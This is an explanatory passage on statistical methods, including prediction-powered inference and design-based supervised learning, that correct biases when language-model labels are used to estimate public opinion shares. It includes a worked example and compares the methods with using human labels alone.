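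Song and colleagues set out three assumptions that the method depends on. The labelled and unlabelled posts must come from the same population, which random sampling ensures. The classifier must not have learned from the human labels used for the correction. The information the classifier needs must be available for every post.

The random sample stops being representative if annotators skip the posts they can't understand and most of those posts contain one side's slang. Song and colleagues note that every method they tested is then biased, including relying on human labels alone.

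Reusing training labels for the correction is an easier mistake to make. A classifier usually does better on its training texts than on new ones, so the correction underestimates its errors and the confidence interval is too narrow. Choosing the prompt that best fits the human labels probably has a similar but milder effect. The simplest solution is to keep some labels out of training and use only those for the correction, but this leaves fewer labels to correct with. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a method for teams that have to train and correct with the same small set of labels, and found that it gave more precise results than setting some aside.

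#### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies want to know how support varies with age, place or party, and so need more than one overall share. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It gives every post a corrected value, which researchers can then use in an ordinary regression:

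corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the post's chance of being chosen for human labelling. The prediction is a statistical model's estimate of the human label, based on the classifier's label and other information about the post. To avoid reusing training labels, Egami and colleagues divide the posts into several groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the others.

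Suppose people label 100 of 10,000 posts at random, so π = 0.01. A favourable post has a prediction of 0.8. If nobody labels it, its corrected value is 0.8. If somebody does, the value is 0.8 + 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20.8. That looks absurd for one post, but the labelled post stands in for 100 posts, so its error counts 100 times. Over many possible samples, the post's average value is

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 20.8 = 1.00

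which is the correct label. The same thing happens with any other prediction, however bad, so errors in the classifier don't bias the final estimate in large samples. Better predictions only make it more precise.

The team must know π, the chance that a post is chosen for human labeling, for every post, and π can't be zero. It can differ between posts, so a study could label 10% of rural posts and 1% of urban ones to get enough of both. But all the posts must be available when the team draws its sample. Labels from March can't correct posts from April if the language has changed, so a study that tracks opinion over time needs new human labels in each period.

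Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 sets of texts with labels from Flan-UL2, an older language model. In a set on misinformation, the model was 78% accurate. Its uncorrected share was off by 9 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone, so adding the model's labels barely reduced the error.

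Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators mistake one side's sarcasm for sincerity, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake.

### Is correction better than human labels alone?

In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, using human labels alone was often the best choice. They tested 21 remedies, which combined three ways of choosing texts for human labelling, three ways of using the labels, and three ways of choosing a language model. Researchers could use the human labels alone, mix them with the model's labels, or mix them and apply a statistical correction. The corrections were design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label the texts that the model has probably mislabelled.

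With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference gave a false positive. With the model's labels, whether or not human labels were mixed in, the false positive rate was 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly.

However, the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Analyzing the mixture without correction treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain, so it finds many differences, both real and false. A correction accounts for the uncertainty, so small differences are no longer significant. Baumann and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, not as a fault in the methods.

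Researchers who use only human labels also miss many differences between groups when they label few posts. Suppose a team labels 50 posts from each of two groups whose true support is 60% and 40%. Even this 20-point gap would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 500 posts from each group, it almost always would be.

When Baumann and colleagues had 1,000 human labels available, using them alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed or reversed differences. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with at least 31% for the models' labels. Egami and colleagues found that correction makes estimates more precise than human labels alone, which seems to conflict with this result. But the gain is small unless the model is accurate, and Baumann and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o and its contemporaries. A model that labels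 95% of a study's posts correctly should make correction more worthwhile, although nobody appears to have repeated the test with current models.

A team that can pay for about 1,000 human labels has little need of a classifier to estimate a single overall share. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes, and the team doesn't have to explain a statistical correction.

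Correction makes more sense when an early check shows that the classifier is accurate and the study compares many groups or looks for small differences. Prediction-powered inference is enough for a few averages, while design-based supervised learning suits regressions and samples that include extra posts from small groups. The Rogan–Gladen formula is a fallback for teams that can't label a sample of the current posts but have recent error rates from very similar posts. These teams should show how the answer changes when a or b is several points lower.

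Baumann and colleagues suggest mixing human and model labels without correction when missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one, as in some replication studies. In public opinion research, this advice suits studies looking for patterns to investigate further. It is hard to justify for a published figure, because the classifier's errors may favour one side and mixing in human labels does almost nothing to remove them.
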